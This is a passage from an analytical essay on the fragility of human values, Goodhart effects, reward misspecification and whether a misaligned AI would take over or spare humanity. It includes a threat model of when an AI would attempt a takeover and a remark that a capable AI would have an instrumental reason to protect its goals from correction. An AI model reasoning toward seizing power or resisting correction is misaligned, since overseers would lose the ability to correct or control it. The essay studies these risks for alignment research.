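The usual argument for fragility relies on the Goodhart effect, in which a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it at extremes. Two similar utility functions may rank familiar outcomes similarly. But a very powerful agent searches a far larger set of outcomes, and across most of that set the two functions may be uncorrelated. The outcome that scores highest on one would then be no better on the other than an outcome picked at random. Most people place almost no value on a random arrangement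 of matter, so they would place almost none on that outcome either.

Carlsmith points out that this isn't a proof, because somebody still has to explain when and why maximizing one function gives a poor result by the other. It doesn't always. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with the work of an agent that wants as many as possible, although the second would be very dissatisfied with the work of the first. People who care only about preventing suffering are another exception. They would have little objection to a universe of paperclips or bare rock, because it would contain no suffering.

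The argument also depends on the agent optimising hard. An AI that tries to be helpful and honest but has a slightly odd idea of honesty might, in ordinary work, behave almost exactly as an honest assistant would. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how much optimisation it would take for such similar values to lead to very different results.

### Why the argument also applies to people

The Goodhart argument, if sound, applies to any two agents with slightly different values, including two people. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful lives in a simulation. Yudkowsky treats both futures as worthless in his thought experiments. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, would ideally fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians, who only want to minimise suffering, might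 consider an empty universe ideal, even though the two groups often think in similar ways and read the same blogs.

Even two classical utilitarians might define pleasure slightly differently, and each might see the universe the other would create as a waste. Taken to its limit, the argument would give you a reason to distrust your own future self, because your values might change a little after you read a book or fall in love.

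Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He suspects that many other people's ideal futures would be pretty great by his own standards, and he expects slightly different versions of one person to reach the same values on reflection. If he is right, some small differences are harmless, and anyone who uses fragility to argue that AI is dangerous needs to explain why an AI's differences wouldn't be harmless too. People have similar bodies, genes, brains and ways of growing up, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to overcome the Goodhart argument, or that less similarity wouldn't be enough.

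One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if adding powerful agents with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be bad too, since each newcomer reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reply to the claim that unfamiliar values are dangerous in themselves. It is less reassuring about an agent with complete control, since people can live with one another's values partly because nobody has that much power.

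Carlsmith therefore suggests that the danger depends as much on the balance of power as on values. But a balance among AIs wouldn't necessarily help people. If several AIs divided up the universe, and one made paperclips while the others made staples and drawing pins, the variety would do little for people who wanted none of these things.

### What fragility adds to arguments about AI takeover

Carlsmith distinguishes three places where fragility might matter in an argument that AI will take over the world. The most obvious is in predicting what a superintelligent AI would do after taking over. If value is fragile and the AI's values are slightly wrong, people would get almost nothing they care about. Yudkowsky's original argument is mainly about this prediction.

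The other two concern whether the AI would try to take over. Suppose it values the world it would create after a takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and a world that people continue to run at *h*. If it cares only about these outcomes, it will make an attempt when its chance of success is greater than *h*. Fragility lowers *h* because an AI with slightly different values would think as little of our ideal future as we would of its. The table shows when this affects the decision.

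| Chance that a takeover succeeds | AI values a human-run world at 0.99 | AI values a human-run world at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Attempts it | Attempts it |
| 20% | Doesn't attempt it | Attempts it |

When takeover is very easy, the argument that an AI would have a reason to take over doesn't depend on human value being fragile. Even if a human-run world would give the AI 99% of what it wants, it could get the last 1% by taking over at almost no risk. An AI with exactly the right values would have the same reason to take over, though the result would be good. Carlsmith notes that the "sovereign" AI Yudkowsky describes, which would want precisely what people would want on reflection, is also supposed to take control and ignore anyone who tries to stop it.

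When takeover is difficult, the fragility of value can determine whether an AI attempts it. An AI that thought a human-run world was nearly worthless might accept a four-in-five chance of failure, whereas one that was fairly happy with our plans wouldn't try. Carlsmith recommends AIs that would refuse to seize power whatever they thought of the results. He grants that current methods can't produce long-term goals accurate enough to pursue without limit, but thinks that such refusals can tolerate more error. He compares them to image classifiers, which are often reliable enough to use even though they misclassify some strange pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

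### When one flaw spoils a good future

The thought experiments so far involve strange minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that people could lose most of the value of the future without any such mind, and perhaps without noticing. They assign human extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things might go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great", and anything above 0.9 a "eutopia".

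Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives. War has ended, nature has recovered, and hardly anyone suffers, including animals. It sounds close to ideal, but it could still contain a serious moral mistake:

- It might be far too small. If happy lives add value without limit, a galaxy full of them could be billions of times better than one solar system.
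- It might mistreat digital minds, for example by letting people own them. Giving them full voting rights could also be a mistake, since they might soon outnumber people and replace human values with their own.
- It might have the wrong idea of wellbeing. If only pleasant experience matters, rich lives full of effort and friendship waste resources that could have produced far more pleasure. If achievement and friendship matter too, a universe of machines in constant bliss would miss nearly everything.

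Moorhouse and MacAskill think such mistakes are normal. For most of history, people lived in societies that practised slavery or subjugated women, and many saw nothing wrong with it. Today, religious conservatives, environmentalists and animal advocates each consider something different a moral catastrophe.

They treat the value of a future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to explain how one mistake can do so much damage. Suppose a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth. The average score is 0.73, but the product is only about 0.03. They compare this to severe depression, which may make a person's life much worse even if they have good health, close friends and plenty of money.

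In their simplest model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. One in a thousand is worth more than 0.48, and only about 1.5% are worth at least half that much.

This result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If the value of a future were the average of its five scores, about 69% of futures would be at least half as good as the one-in-a-thousand future. The result also depends on assuming the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about wellbeing. If all five factors always had the same score and we still multiplied them, the figure would be about 13%. The model shows how a future could be good in most respects and still lose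 most of its value, but it isn't evidence that real futures work this way.

### Why easygoing moral views are hard to construct

Whether one flaw ruins a future also depends on the moral view used to judge it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range. They consider the futures that might follow if people tried no harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes, and suggest that a view is fussy if it counts fewer than about 1% of those futures as mostly great.

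Common sense seems easygoing, but they find it surprisingly difficult to state an easygoing view precisely. The table summarises the main options.

| How the view measures value | What it takes to reach half of the best feasible value |
|---|---|
| More resources always add value in proportion | Use most of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, and use them in nearly the best way |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Much the same, because humanity can change so little of a vast universe that its effect is still roughly proportional |
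| Humanity's contribution has an upper limit, and good and bad things count separately | Avoid almost everything bad |
| Humanity's contribution has an upper limit, and bad things cancel good ones first | Produce somewhat more good than bad |

Only the last view is easygoing. To see how it differs from the one above it, let one unit of good be a common-sense utopia around one star, and let one unit of bad be just enough to cancel it. Suppose that *x* units are worth 1 − 2<sup>−*x*</sup>, so that one unit is worth 0.5 and a very large number is worth almost 1, and that a civilisation produces a million units of good and two of bad. The view above counts good and bad separately, so the good is worth almost 1, the bad subtracts 0.75, and the future is worth about 0.25. The last view cancels them first, which leaves 999,998 units of good and a future worth almost 1.

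Cancelling also has odd results. A million units of good and a million of bad would be worth nothing, the same as extinction. Adding one happy solar system would then raise the value to 0.5, even though a million others were still miserable. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that if bad futures have no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible one could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so extinction might be better on this view.

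But fussy views also have unattractive consequences. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this view can seem fanatical. Every option in the table conflicts with common sense somewhere, so the oddities of the easygoing view aren't a decisive reason to reject it.

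Someone who is unsure which view is right might reasonably take an average. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person gives equal weight to three views, which value a common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, so the utopia would be mostly great. They object that this method makes each view's influence depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers in the 1920s began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, the method would have cut the first view's influence by a factor of more than a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give that view more influence, but they acknowledge that reasonable methods give different answers about which choices are best.

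### Whether reflection would bring values together

People can achieve a rare outcome if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. A narrow range of good futures would therefore be less worrying if people, or AIs, came to agree on what made those futures good.

Forethought argues that much of people's apparent agreement about values concerns means, and that it will break down as technology lets people optimise for more exact ends. Most people now want health, prosperity and freedom, and many of their political arguments are about facts. Like Ann and Beth, someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want can agree for now that health is good, since illness interferes with both. If they could redesign minds, the first might prefer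 one in undivided bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would see little value in it.

People also have practical reasons to go along with their neighbours. Mormons practised polygamy until the US government put intense pressure on their church. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual errors, but people could choose advisers who shared their convictions, or ignore advice they found alien.

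Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and walk ten metres must still be close, but they may not be after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. But the comparison assumes that nothing draws them together. Two hikers who start on different sides of a mountain and always walk uphill may meet at the top.

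Objective moral truths might be a point where different values converge. Forethought thinks that convergence is more likely if such truths exist, but that people who discovered them might find them too strange to act on. If they don't exist, it sees little reason for different people to agree exactly. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which possible experience produces the most happiness for a given amount of computing power. The range of possible experiences is vast, nobody has had most of them, and shared human preferences don't settle the question.

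This affects the argument from shared architecture. Many people expect that, on reflection, humans would agree with one another but not with AIs. Forethought finds this less plausible than broad agreement that includes AIs, or almost no agreement even among humans. If only a very narrow range of futures is good enough, what people have in common is too vague to guide them all to it. Anything strong enough to do so, such as much better arguments for one view, might persuade AIs and aliens too. But if a wide range is good enough, a rough similarity among humans could be sufficient, and AIs might lack it.

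Agreement may also be unnecessary if people with different values can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works less well when both sides want ever more resources for different purposes, and threats could make the outcome much worse. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average. After considering arguments like these, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

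### A small fraction of an enormous good

In an example from Forethought's *Better Futures*, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would gain only 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), whereas making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%). But even a small percentage of the best feasible value could be an immense amount. If the best feasible future were a trillion times better than the world today, a future worth 1% of it would still be ten billion times better.

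Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that futures far below the best might be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". For many of these futures, their view implies that we should give up a guarantee of that future for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. They accept this implication, but many people would reject it. Someone who would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over that gamble values the utopia more than half as much as the best feasible future, and so has little reason to regard an AI that brought it about as a disaster.

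This objection doesn't help with the futures in Yudkowsky's thought experiments, such as a mind that replays one experience forever or a universe with nobody conscious in it. He thinks these futures contain almost nothing of value, rather than a disappointing fraction of what a better future would contain.

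## How similar two utility functions must be

A slightly wrong utility function can lead to a nearly worthless future if it greatly overrates a single outcome, because an agent that searches widely enough will find that outcome. Small errors spread over every outcome do little harm, however hard the agent optimises.

### When a close match is enough

Let *U* be people's utility function and *V* the agent's, and suppose the two never differ by more than *e* on any outcome within the agent's reach. Let *h* be the outcome people would choose and *a* the outcome the agent chooses. Then

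*U*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*a*) − *e* ≥ *V*(*h*) − *e* ≥ *U*(*h*) − 2*e*.

The outer steps hold because the functions differ by at most *e*, and the middle step holds because the agent rates *a* at least as highly as *h*. People therefore lose at most 2*e*, no matter how powerful the agent is. If the best reachable future is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and the agent is never wrong by more than 0.05, it chooses a future worth at least 0.9.

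The bound also covers plans with uncertain results, because the average error can't be larger than the largest error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves similar bounds for agents that act over many steps.

This makes the fragility thesis more precise. If an agent's favourite future is nearly worthless to people, its utility function and theirs must disagree about some reachable outcome by at least about half the distance between the best future and the worst, even if they agree on average.

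### One error in a million outcomes

Suppose an agent can bring about any of a million outcomes, whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It rates 999,999 of them perfectly but gives one worthless outcome a score of 2. The correlation between the true values and the agent's ratings is about 0.99998, and the average error is 0.000002. The agent will still choose the worthless outcome, because nothing else scores above 1. The 2*e* bound doesn't rule this out, because *e* is 2.

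Someone who checked 1,000 of the outcomes at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding no error. The example shows that very high average agreement can't rule out errors like this one, though it doesn't show that real systems have them.

### Undervaluing a good and leaving it out

An agent can also misjudge how much a good matters. Suppose a fixed budget is divided among ten goods, and human value is the geometric mean of the amounts, the tenth root of their product. People would then spend a tenth of the budget on each good. An agent with different weights would divide the budget in proportion to those weights. The table shows what people lose when the agent gives one good too little weight and splits the remaining weight evenly among the other nine.

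| Weight the agent gives the neglected good | Its share of the budget | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct weight | 5% | 2% |
| A tenth | 1% | 13% |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 31% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

Halving a weight reduces total value only slightly because the other nine goods each get about 5.6% more, which makes up for most of the loss. Leaving the good out reduces total value to zero because the geometric mean, like Moorhouse and MacAskill's product of factors, is zero whenever any one good is zero.

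That result depends on the good being essential. If human value were the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, each good would still bring diminishing returns, but people could do without any one of them, and leaving one out would reduce value by only about 5%. If value were just the sum of the amounts, leaving one out wouldn't reduce it at all. Consciousness may well be essential in this sense, but puns presumably aren't.

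### What happens to goods the objective doesn't mention

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. People always prefer more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's changes to the world eventually settle down, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could still reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something in its objective.

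This becomes a catastrophe if two further conditions hold. First, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must make the world either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall low enough. Optimising any incomplete objective for long enough will then push people's utility below any level they choose.

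Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no amount can fall below zero, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, a loss of 29%. The unlimited losses in the theorem require attributes that can fall much further than these.

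Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is for the robot to leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. This is hard because designers would have to protect things they hadn't thought to list. The other is for people to regularly replace the objective with one that mentions whatever currently matters most to them. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can respond, or interfere with the updates. A wasteful robot might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone could react, so the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state.

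### Measuring the distance between two functions

Developers often train an AI with a reward function, which scores each step the AI takes, and many now learn this function from people's judgements. Researchers measure the harm from a flawed reward function by its regret, the value people lose when an agent optimises it instead of the true one.

Watching an agent behave well doesn't establish that regret will stay low. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

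They therefore compare the functions directly. Their measure, EPIC, first removes differences that can't affect which behaviour is best, such as a constant added to every reward. It then finds the correlation *ρ* between the two functions over a chosen set of situations and converts it into a distance,

√((1 − *ρ*)/2),

which runs from 0 to 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret can't exceed a certain multiple of this distance. The multiple includes a coverage factor, *K*, which is large if optimisation leads the agent to situations that were rare in the comparison.

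In the million-outcome example, treated as a single choice, the distance is only about 0.0035. But the agent is certain to pick an outcome that made up one millionth of the comparison, so *K* is a million. The theorem's upper bound on regret is then more than 30,000, although the largest possible regret is 1.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of measures with a stronger guarantee. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and the distance is zero only if the two functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order. In a test on 49,152 pairs of randomly generated reward functions, one STARC measure correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

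But how small the distance must be depends on the environment, because the guarantee contains a constant that varies between environments. In the million-outcome example, the two functions are also only about 0.0035 apart under a common version of STARC, even though the agent loses everything, so the constant there must be at least 280. Distance measures can compare two candidate functions, but a distance of 0.0035 isn't reassuring until we know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach.

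Estimating these distances is also difficult. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned functions on situations outside their training data, where the functions' scores are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem that researchers may be able to sample only a few of the possible situations.

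### How far an agent goes beyond its training

A standard inequality shows why rare situations matter so much. However an agent acts, the average error in its valuation of the results is at most

√(*C* × mean squared error in training).

Here *C* is 1 if the agent's actions produce the same mix of outcomes as the training data, and it grows as the agent concentrates on outcomes that were rare there. In the million-outcome example, the mean squared error is 0.000004 and *C* is a million, so the limit is 2, which is exactly the agent's error about the outcome it chooses. If a trillion outcomes were equally common in training and the agent chose one of them, the mean squared error would have to be below 0.00000000000001 to keep the limit under 0.1. If the agent chooses an outcome that never occurred in training, *C* is infinite, so accuracy on the training data does not limit the agent's error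 about that outcome.

Recent work on training language models has the same structure. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats a coefficient of this kind as amplifying the reward function's errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) observes that bounded rewards keep the error bounded, but the coverage factor can still grow without limit. It therefore focuses on choosing examples for people to judge that cover the outputs training might lead the model to produce.

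### Why rare, very large errors matter

Carlsmith complained that the Goodhart argument doesn't explain when the link between two utility functions breaks down. That depends partly on how common very large errors are. Suppose an outcome's score is its true value plus an independent error, and true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors might be light-tailed, which means very large ones are extremely rare, as they would be if errors followed the same bell curve. Or they might be heavy-tailed, which means very large ones are more common. For example, if the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1, one error in 10,000 is above 100. The table shows the average true value of outcomes whose scores pass a given threshold.

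| Score above | Average true value, light-tailed errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With light-tailed errors, true value accounts for about half of a very high score. The agent overestimates what it will get, but searching harder still produces better outcomes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from an enormous true value, so the agent gets closer to picking at random as it searches harder.

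*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for independent errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, in which the score no longer tracks the goal among the very highest scorers, but the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises. The light-tailed column is an example of this benign form.

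Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that errors are independent of true value. If both follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings on average

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

points of true value, where *a* is the variance of true value, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance. Their result that the Goodhart effect is benign requires true value to vary more than the error. Otherwise even light-tailed errors can be harmful. If *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value. In another of their examples, the largest errors go with the least valuable outcomes, and optimising the score drives true value to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to general-purpose AI and argues that a training objective is at best a proxy for the true goal.

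There is a little evidence about which case applies to language models. Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, to score tens of thousands of pieces of text, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score, but found only text with modest scores. These results are mildly encouraging, but they think real errors probably aren't independent of true value, and future reward functions could have heavier tails.

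They also found that a common safeguard may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. Developers who train a model on a reward function often penalise it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model behaves as before in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 and in the remaining case produces something that the reward function overrates by a million. Its average reward rises by about 10, but the penalty is tiny because its behaviour has hardly changed. A reward function with an upper limit would remove the incentive to do this, because no single case could add so much reward.

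### Whether learned values fail in the same way

Grace objects that the usual illustrations of fragility involve someone writing down human values by hand and leaving something out. Someone who described a face this way might forget to mention nostrils. A system that learned from photographs would make different mistakes, and most of its imperfect faces would still look very much like faces. An AI that learned about human flourishing from many examples might likewise get the weights slightly wrong without leaving out anything essential. In the ten-goods example, slightly wrong weights lose 2% of the value, while leaving out a good loses all of it.

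The comparison works best for a system that produces typical examples. A program that draws faces stays close to the faces it has seen, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made images that image classifiers labelled with near certainty, although people couldn't recognise anything in them. Those classifiers had also learned from examples. So Grace is probably right about an AI that helps to run hospitals and schools much like today's, because its plans would stay close to situations that people have already judged. An AI that redesigned minds, or chose what to do with a galaxy, would go far beyond those situations.

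Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment very well and pursues a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. They doubt that learning could supply enough information to make such an objective safe. Any one safe outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the objective must favour a safe outcome whichever outcomes are reachable. They prove that a safe objective must therefore contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what people want, where *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome and *D* measures how hard it is to pick out a safe one.

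Suppose maximising an arbitrary objective would produce a future worth roughly 0.001, and anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, far less than a modern language model contains. If *p* is one in a trillion, it needs at least half a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

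Their theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but the groups are still independent. Human values are much more regular. Someone who knows that torture is bad in Paris can infer that it would be bad on Mars. Grace's argument about faces relies on this kind of generalisation, so the theorem is a warning mainly about outcomes too strange for familiar judgements to cover.

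Grace also points out that people have to get an AI's values right at the first attempt only if it suddenly takes over the world. Companies and political movements already pursue goals that most people don't share, and laws and social pressure hold them back. If AI gained influence gradually, the outcome would depend on whether people could correct its values faster than its influence grew.

The 2*e* bound roughly shows what successful correction would achieve. Suppose an AI's largest error grows by 0.02 a year, and people remove 30% of it each year. The error will settle at about 0.067, so people will lose at most 0.13 of the best feasible value. If they remove only 5% a year, the error will settle at 0.4 and the bound rises to 0.8. If they stop, the error will keep growing. But people can correct only the errors they find, and the largest error may concern an outcome that nobody has considered.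 A capable AI would also have an instrumental reason to protect its goals from correction.

### Optimising less

The agent in the million-outcome example would be nearly harmless if it considered fewer options. The table shows the average true value of its choice when it picks the outcome it rates highest from a random sample.

| Outcomes considered | Average true value of its choice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 |
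| 1,000 | 0.998 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 |
| 500,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

More search helps at first, because the agent finds better options. Beyond about 1,000 outcomes, further search gains little, and the risk of including the overrated outcome keeps rising. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result called Goldilocks' Law. However little information people can provide about their preferences, some combination of objective and optimisation pressure will do better than acting without any information, as long as some uninformed ways of acting are better than others.

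The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation differently. It picks at random from the highest-rated fraction of a set of ordinary actions, rather than taking its favourite. If the agent in the example picked at random from its top 1,000 outcomes, it would choose the worthless one only once in 1,000 times, and its choices would be worth 0.9985 on average. A quantilizer that picks from the top 0.1% makes an action at most 1,000 times likelier than it was in the original set, so that set must be safe enough for such an increase to be tolerable.

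The best amount of optimisation varies from task to task. If the million outcomes contained 100 errors instead of one, the agent would do best by considering about 100 outcomes, not 1,000. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) reports an experiment where an imperfect evaluator chose among control programs for simulated bodies. When it chose from 32 candidates instead of 8, regret on a walking task rose from 0.047 to 0.083, but regret on a running task fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. Designers of a powerful AI wouldn't know in advance whether its task was more like the walking one or the running one.

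An agent could also search widely but distrust high scores that it has little evidence for. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares an agent that takes the highest-scoring option with a pessimistic one that allows for how wrong each score might be. The pessimistic agent's guarantee depends on training data that covers the best way of acting, while the other agent's depends on data about every option that might look best. If ten evaluators each overrated a different worthless outcome, an agent that gave every outcome the lowest of its ten scores would avoid all ten mistakes. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining several measures of the same goal. Combining evaluators only works if they make different mistakes, and language models that learned from much the same text may well make the same ones.

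All these methods give up some possible benefits. A cautious AI might miss a cure that looked too unlike anything in its training. Competing companies would also be tempted to let their systems search a little harder, and they might see only gains until a system found something it badly overrated.

### Applying the results to selection and shared architecture

Selection can make an agent's values accurate for the outcomes that affected its ancestors' survival. It doesn't limit the agent's errors about other outcomes, so the 2*e* bound doesn't apply once the agent can cause new ones. In terms of coverage, *C* is infinite for every outcome that never occurred while the agents were competing.

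Selection also turns means into ends, and even a slight error of this kind can be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a case like this one. Someone loves a concert that happens about once every thousand days. They value going at 100, but they have to queue the day before, which they value at -1. If they go every time, they gain about 0.1 a day on average. If an agent acting for them values queueing at 0.5 for its own sake, it will stay in the queue forever, because 0.5 a day is more than the 0.1 it would get from going to the concerts. The person will then lose 1 every day. The agent overvalues queueing by only 1.5, which is small compared with the concert's value of 100 but large compared with the 0.1 a day that the best plan achieves.

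Agents that learn from people's choices could easily make this mistake. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning from choices can't distinguish these reasons, and may treat what people choose for its consequences as something they enjoy.

Selection among social agents could also produce an AI that helps its copies but, having no use for people, gives human welfare no weight at all. That would be a much worse error than giving it some weight, but too little.

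Shared architecture could produce either kind of error. A machine with all the human social drives at somewhat different strengths would probably misjudge how much various goods matter, and it might lose only a few per cent of their value. A machine that lacked one of the drives might leave out something essential. Byrnes gives the example of an AI with sympathy but no pride in respecting people's wishes, which might drug people to keep them happy. Including every important drive would therefore matter more than matching the human strength of each one. But small differences in strength could still have larger effects if the machine settled conflicts between its drives by letting the strongest one win.

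Language models are less likely to leave out a good that people often write about, and human writing mentions nearly everything that people are known to value. But most of the evidence about the models' values consists of averages, which can hide important differences. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models and people, which is lower than the correlation in the million-outcome example, where the agent chooses a worthless future. Trhlik and colleagues' correlation of 0.96 between contexts has the same limitation.

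A more useful test would look for the outcomes a model overrates most, which ordinary questions about forests and parrots are unlikely to uncover. Researchers could have the model search for the futures it ranks highest, show them to people, and correct the model wherever people strongly disagreed. But the test would become less reliable as the futures became stranger, because people would be less sure what they thought of them.

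## Whether a little concern for people would be enough

An AI could want a very different future from the one people want and still leave them room to live. Many drivers will brake for a hedgehog, though few know or care what kind of world it would prefer. Whether that much concern from a powerful AI would be enough depends on whether the standard is that people survive and live well or, much more demandingly, that the future contains most of the good it could.

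### What a trillionth of the universe would buy

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares explains why an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. Living things contain energy that it could use. Even if it ignored them, it might enclose the sun to collect light, which would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligent AI might also build another that could rival it.

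Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that these gains are tiny. He guessed that an AI that spared humanity would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. Most of that loss would come from delay, since keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on protecting wild places and other causes that do little for them. When an AI would give up so little, even a faint preference for or against people could decide what happens to them.

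A trillionth of the universe is also a lot. If each of the 20 billion or so galaxies within reach has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of them is 2 billion stars, or one for every four people alive today.

That would easily meet the first standard but might not meet the second. Suppose the AI turned everything else into paperclips. If happy lives add value without limit, people would achieve only about a trillionth of the value the future could have had. If there is an upper limit to the value humanity can contribute, and a few thousand happy solar systems come close to it, almost none of that value would be lost.

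Soares cared mainly about the second standard. He didn't rule out that humanity might get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he thought this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

### How an agent would divide its resources

How much an AI gives people depends on the shape of its values as well as their strength. Let *w* be the weight it gives to people's welfare and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to paperclips, and let *y* and *x* be the shares of its resources that it spends on each. If its returns diminish logarithmically, it maximises

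*w* ln *y* + (1 − *w*) ln *x*,

and it does best by giving people exactly the share *w*. If it values each thing by the square root of the amount, its returns diminish more slowly and people get only about *w*². If its value is linear in resources, so that twice as much is always twice as good, it spends everything on whichever thing has the larger weight.

| Weight on people's welfare | Share with logarithmic returns | Share with square-root returns | Share with linear returns |
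|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Nothing |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | Nothing |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion billion | Nothing |

By Christiano's estimate, the logarithmic agent would spare humanity in every row. The square-root agent would spare humanity in the first row, might in the second, and would not in the third. If value grows in proportion to resources, none of these agents would come close to meeting the second standard.

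The apparently hopeless result in the last column depends on assuming that the AI treats people's welfare as something to produce in ever larger amounts. It might instead care about the people who already exist, who need only a fixed amount of resources. Suppose an AI's value is linear in paperclips, but it also values humanity's survival as much as a millionth of a universe of paperclips. If sparing people means giving up a billionth of those paperclips, the AI values their survival a thousand times as much as what it gives up. So even an AI that always wants more of something else could spare people, as long as its concern for them was easy to satisfy.

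### Whether an AI would care even slightly

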